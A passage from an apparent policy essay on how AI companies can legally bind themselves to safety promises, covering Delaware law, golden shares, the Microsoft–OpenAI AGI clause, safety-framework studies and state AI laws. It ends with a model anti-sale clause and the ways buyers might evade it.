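This order is only approximate. A contract can outlast a certificate if the other party refuses to change the contract and the founders are free to rewrite the certificate. A trust also depends on the certificate, which usually creates the special share that gives the trust its power. Companies can also easily ignore some instruments that are hard to undo.

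The first two rows cover most of what AI companies have promised. Altman's 2026 principles omitted the stop-and-assist clause without explanation, and Anthropic's board narrowed the company's pause pledge by approving a new version of its policy. Both companies were entitled to make these changes, and neither faced any penalty visible to outsiders.

### Dropping a public purpose in Delaware

Since July 2020, a Delaware company has been able to give up public benefit status with the approval of a majority of its outstanding shares, rather than two-thirds (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Shareholders who objected also lost a statutory right to have a court value their shares, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020).

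The change now follows the ordinary procedure in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board adopts a resolution declaring the change advisable. Then a majority of all the outstanding voting shares must approve it, along with a majority of any class that has a separate vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no. If a company has 100 million votes and the holders of only 70 million take part, the change needs more than 71% of the votes cast.

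Founders can make a company's purpose harder to drop by setting a higher voting threshold in the certificate of incorporation. If the certificate requires 80% of the votes to drop the purpose, the law also requires 80% to remove that rule. Otherwise, a bare majority could lower the threshold and then drop the purpose.

Holders of a class of shares also vote separately on any amendment that would harm the class's special rights, even if the class has only one share. This is the main legal strength of a special share, but the holder gets no automatic vote on a change that damages the mission without affecting the share's own rights. Delaware's courts have also treated mergers as different from amendments, so a company might merge into a shell whose certificate lacks the promise, unless its own certificate requires the holder's consent to such a merger.

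The people the public purpose is supposed to benefit cannot enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe them no duty because of that purpose. Only shareholders who meet the 2% or $2 million ownership threshold can sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit.

The same subchapter gives founders two ways to strengthen the purpose. The certificate can state that a serious failure to balance the interests counts as bad faith, which could expose directors to personal damages. Directors would then have more to lose by breaking the commitment, although this would probably also scare off some good directors. The second option has fewer drawbacks. The company must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, and the certificate can require it to publish this report more often and use an outside standard, which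 would make a breach easier to notice.

### How far directors can bind their successors

A board cannot, on its own, limit the authority of the next board. In 1998 Mentor Graphics made a hostile offer for Quickturn, a company that made equipment for testing chip designs. Quickturn's directors changed its poison pill, a takeover defense, so that if shareholders elected a new majority, the new directors could not cancel the pill for six months to let Mentor buy the company. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the change in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, holding that any limit on a board's authority must be in the company's certificate of incorporation. Quickturn's certificate contained no such limit.

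An AI company's board cannot pass a resolution that stops future directors from selling the company, even for six months. The certificate of incorporation can, because it may define and limit the directors' powers, as FindLaw's *Jones Apparel* explains.

The law on contracts has changed recently. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis signed a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his approval for a long list of decisions. In February 2024 a Delaware trial judge ruled that restrictions this broad had to be in the bank's certificate of incorporation. According to Mondaq's *Moelis and Its Aftermath*, the judge noted that the bank could have achieved nearly all of this with a "golden share", a share with control rights but no economic rights.

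Within five months, the legislature responded with the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), which lets a company contract with a shareholder not to do certain things, or to get someone's consent first, if the shareholder gives something in return. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the plaintiff had sued too late, nearly ten years after the bank and its founder signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

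Under the new Delaware law, a founder or a charity that buys shares could get a contractual veto over the sale of an AI company. But the law allows penalties only against the company, and the directors still owe all their usual duties when they decide whether to perform or break the contract. The contract is also unenforceable where it contradicts the company's certificate of incorporation.

Directors may have a duty to break a contract. In a 2017 case, the directors of ODN Holding had sold parts of the business to raise cash for a promised buyback of an investor's preferred shares. The court refused to dismiss a claim that the sales had harmed the ordinary shareholders. Arnold & Porter (2018) concluded that directors may sometimes have to commit an "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract and paying damages because that costs the company less than keeping it. A contract that required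 an AI company to stop training would invite the same argument. The party enforcing such a contract would do better to ask for a court order than for damages, because an order that blocks the training also prevents the company from gaining by it.

### Could a company promise to destroy itself?

Suppose a company wanted to promise that its models would never be better than second best, and that it would destroy itself if they ever took the lead. The law only partly supports the pessimistic view that no legal document would hold the company to this promise. On that view, the owners of an important company nearly always find a way to do what they want, whichever legal instrument the company uses.

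The board cannot remove a promise from the company's certificate of incorporation without the shareholders' approval. If the certificate requires 90% of the votes to amend it, holders of a little over 10% can block the change. But if everyone with a vote wants the promise gone, they can remove it, and a judge would probably allow this even if the certificate forbids it. At least one voter must therefore be somebody who gains nothing by breaking the promise.

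A nonprofit owner could enforce the company's promise, but the nonprofit's directors might choose not to. An attorney general can sue them, but may settle for less than the original promise. In 2025, attorneys general won several conditions from OpenAI but let it abolish its profit caps.

The pessimist also expects the government to stop a company from destroying its models or chips, especially if creditors would go unpaid. A solvent company can generally delete a model before anyone demands it. But a government order, a lawsuit or a shortage of money can each make the deletion unlawful, and a company that has just taken the lead in AI will probably face at least one of these. The company could instead promise to hand its value to its lenders, but the owners could escape that promise by renegotiating the debt, since a borrower and a lender can rewrite a loan whenever both agree.

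Another objection is that judges dislike companies that deliberately destroy their shareholders' investment. This is a serious problem for an ordinary corporation, and the ODN case makes it worse. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a better defence, particularly if every investor bought shares under a certificate that contained the promise. The directors would still have to persuade a judge that a reasonable person could destroy a profitable company over a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

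The pessimist thinks one device might work. The company could give a trusted critic of AI development non-voting shares, perhaps 90% of the total, which would turn into voting shares if the company took the lead. A judge would probably respect this, since the critic would have owned the shares all along. But the critic would then have a stake worth billions of dollars, and so a strong incentive to decide that racing was acceptable this time. The golden share in the Moelis ruling largely solves this problem, because its holder can have voting power without a large financial stake. Anthropic's trust uses the same principle.

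Even an incorruptible holder would need a workable trigger, and "taking the lead" is a poor one. If a company in second place had promised to destroy itself if it took the lead, the export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 might have put it in first place overnight and obliged it to keep that promise.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known trigger in the industry was a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI, so that investors would not control a technology meant for everyone. The clause lasted almost seven years and never took effect. Willison (2026) followed its wording across successive announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

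In 2019 OpenAI said only that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The public definition of AGI was the one in the OpenAI Charter, which two companies with billions of dollars at stake could have disputed for years. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had replaced that definition with a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

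A profit test is easier to measure, but it tracks earnings rather than capability. A company with a brilliant system might earn very little if it had many competitors, while another could earn $100 billion from advertising. The test was also not fully objective, because it depended on a forecast of what the systems could earn.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent expert panel, but it could only verify a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

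OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

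Microsoft and OpenAI ended the AGI clause in their contract because both wanted certainty and each had something to trade. Under the amendment, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that its licence would suddenly end. The clause's vague wording was not the cause, because the companies had opposite interests in whether AGI had arrived and would have checked each other's claims quite well. The public had the most to lose from the amendment and was not a party to the contract. A company that wants such a clause to last should give an outsider the right to enforce it and require that outsider's consent to any change.

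### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

It is difficult to tell what makes a commitment hard to break, partly because many of AI companies' promises are too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

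Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The companies could therefore do much better without inventing new practices, which suggests that the low scores don't only reflect an unrealistic standard for a young industry. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

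Enforcement depends heavily on how the frameworks are worded. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing, so under the simple test, the chance of enforcement is close to zero. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

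These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. It used public information to score 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they chose not to describe. But outsiders cannot rely much on such a promise if they cannot find out whether the company kept it.

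The clearest failures involve promises with a number attached, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which reportedly never received close to that. Broken numerical promises are easier to catch, so this doesn't show that companies break them more often. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and called the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among them, while noting that they are the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems. He made all the ratings himself and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree with some of them.

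### What state law adds to a safety framework

California has turned part of this voluntary system into law. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how its internal governance ensures that staff apply the rules. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about whether it is complying. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. Stelling and colleagues put these at up to $1 million per violation, but note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

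New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither state's rules on frameworks specify what a company must do if it is acquired, its leaders abandon the mission or a rival gets ahead. The rules deal with catastrophic risks from models, so they come closest to Shovelain's entry about dangerous AGI arriving before safety. A new owner would have to follow the existing framework at first, but it could replace it with a weaker one and publish its reasons, and the law would then enforce the weaker version.

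A company could try to use these laws to enforce its own contingency plan by writing into its framework that outsiders must approve any sale. California might then be able to fine it for selling without their approval. But the company could delete the requirement before selling. Even if the fine were certain, $1 million is tiny compared with the gain from selling a frontier developer, so it would deter only decision-makers who stood to gain less than the fine.

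Penalties are heavier in Europe, where the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches by developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $68 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which also requires a safety framework. Like the state laws, though, the European rules cover what models might do, not who owns the company.

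### Publishing who can stop what

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that a company start by publishing a "governance map", which it could do without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. The map would show who can stop a training run, a release or a running AI agent, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. The paper also proposes that each company publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to check it.

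A useful standard requires each answer to include a named person, a date, and a number that somebody else could measure. The answer must also include a stop that the company has used or tested, or admit that it has done neither. Under this standard, "we have not yet stopped anything" is a better answer than a description of a process.

OpenAI could give a fairly good answer about releases. Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt them, and conditions set in October 2025 secure its power. He has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI's answer would be much weaker on training runs and on agents in internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began. The exercise can therefore show which of a company's activities nobody has the power to stop, even when the company answers honestly.

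Publishing a map makes a breach easier to notice but adds no penalty beyond embarrassment. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and regard publication as the first of three stages. In the second, a contract would give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, and in the third, a law would make the arrangement last. They warn that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. To make this harder, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised companies. A fund shared by the participating laboratories would pay the supervisor, so no company could punish it by withholding a fee.

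One proposal is that the stops on training and release should become binding only after a set number of laboratories have signed. This would protect the first company to sign, but it would also turn separate promises into an agreement among competitors about the pace of development, which American competition law may not allow.

The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its practical advice. It lists 50 older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and argues that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But the list includes only safeguards that became well known, so it can't show how many rules that started the same way failed. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

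### A model clause, and how to evade it

The clause below is for the imaginary company that received an offer from a cloud-computing firm. It covers a sale because a sale has the clearest trigger. It belongs in the certificate of incorporation, since a board resolution would not bind later directors.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Anyone agrees to acquire at least half of the company's votes, the right to appoint most of its directors, or the weights of its most capable model. The clause also applies if anyone hires more than a fifth of the company's researchers within 12 months and licenses that model. |
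| Decider | A panel of three, by majority vote. Members may not own shares in the company or the buyer, have worked for either in the past five years, or join either within three years of leaving the panel. As trustees, they hold the company's single Class M share, which pays no dividends. |
| Deadline | 30 days after the panel has received all the deal documents. If the panel does not reply, the answer is no. |
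| Response | The company may not complete the deal unless the buyer signs a contract with the panel that gives two named outside evaluators 30 days with every new frontier model before release. The panel may ask a court to block a deal or a release that breaks these terms. |
| Funding | The company pays $20 million into an account that only the panel controls when it adopts the clause. The buyer adds another $20 million when the deal closes. |
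| Amendment | A change needs 80% of all votes and the consent of the Class M share, even if the company makes it through a merger or by moving to another state. |

The buyer's lawyers would probably first try to get around the headcount threshold. The buyer could hire the best 19% of the researchers and license the model without triggering the clause. Setting the threshold at a fifth of the research payroll instead would help, because the best researchers usually earn the most. The buyer could still hire a second group after 12 months, but by then the models it licensed would be out of date.

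The company could also get around the clause by moving its newest model into a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary. The clause mentions only the company's own model, so it needs the words "or of any company it controls". After the sale, the buyer could call its next system a minor update to avoid the 30-day wait. Defining a minor update by computing power or scores on outside tests would make this harder, though the panel would have to revise the definition every year or two.

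A more serious gap is that the clause doesn't specify who replaces a panel member who resigns or dies. If the board chooses replacements, managers who want to sell can wait for two vacancies and fill them with friends. The sitting members should choose their successors, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did, and the clause should prevent the owner from changing the members' terms.

The company could not get around the veto by withholding documents, because the 30 days would never begin and the deal could not close. But if the company ran out of money, the panel's consent might count for little. A bankruptcy court can sell a company's assets to pay its creditors, and judges do not like private vetoes that get in the way. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce a golden share that a creditor had obtained to stop an energy company from filing for bankruptcy. The clause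 could require managers to warn the panel when the company has less than six months of cash left, which would give the panel time to look for an acceptable buyer while the veto still works.

The hardest evasion to prevent is a mass departure of staff. Employees could announce that they will all join the buyer unless the panel approves the deal, much as OpenAI's employees threatened to join Microsoft in 2023. The panel could still refuse to let the buyer license the models, and it would have the money to go to court. But the company would have hardly any staff left, and $20 million would not persuade several hundred researchers to stay.
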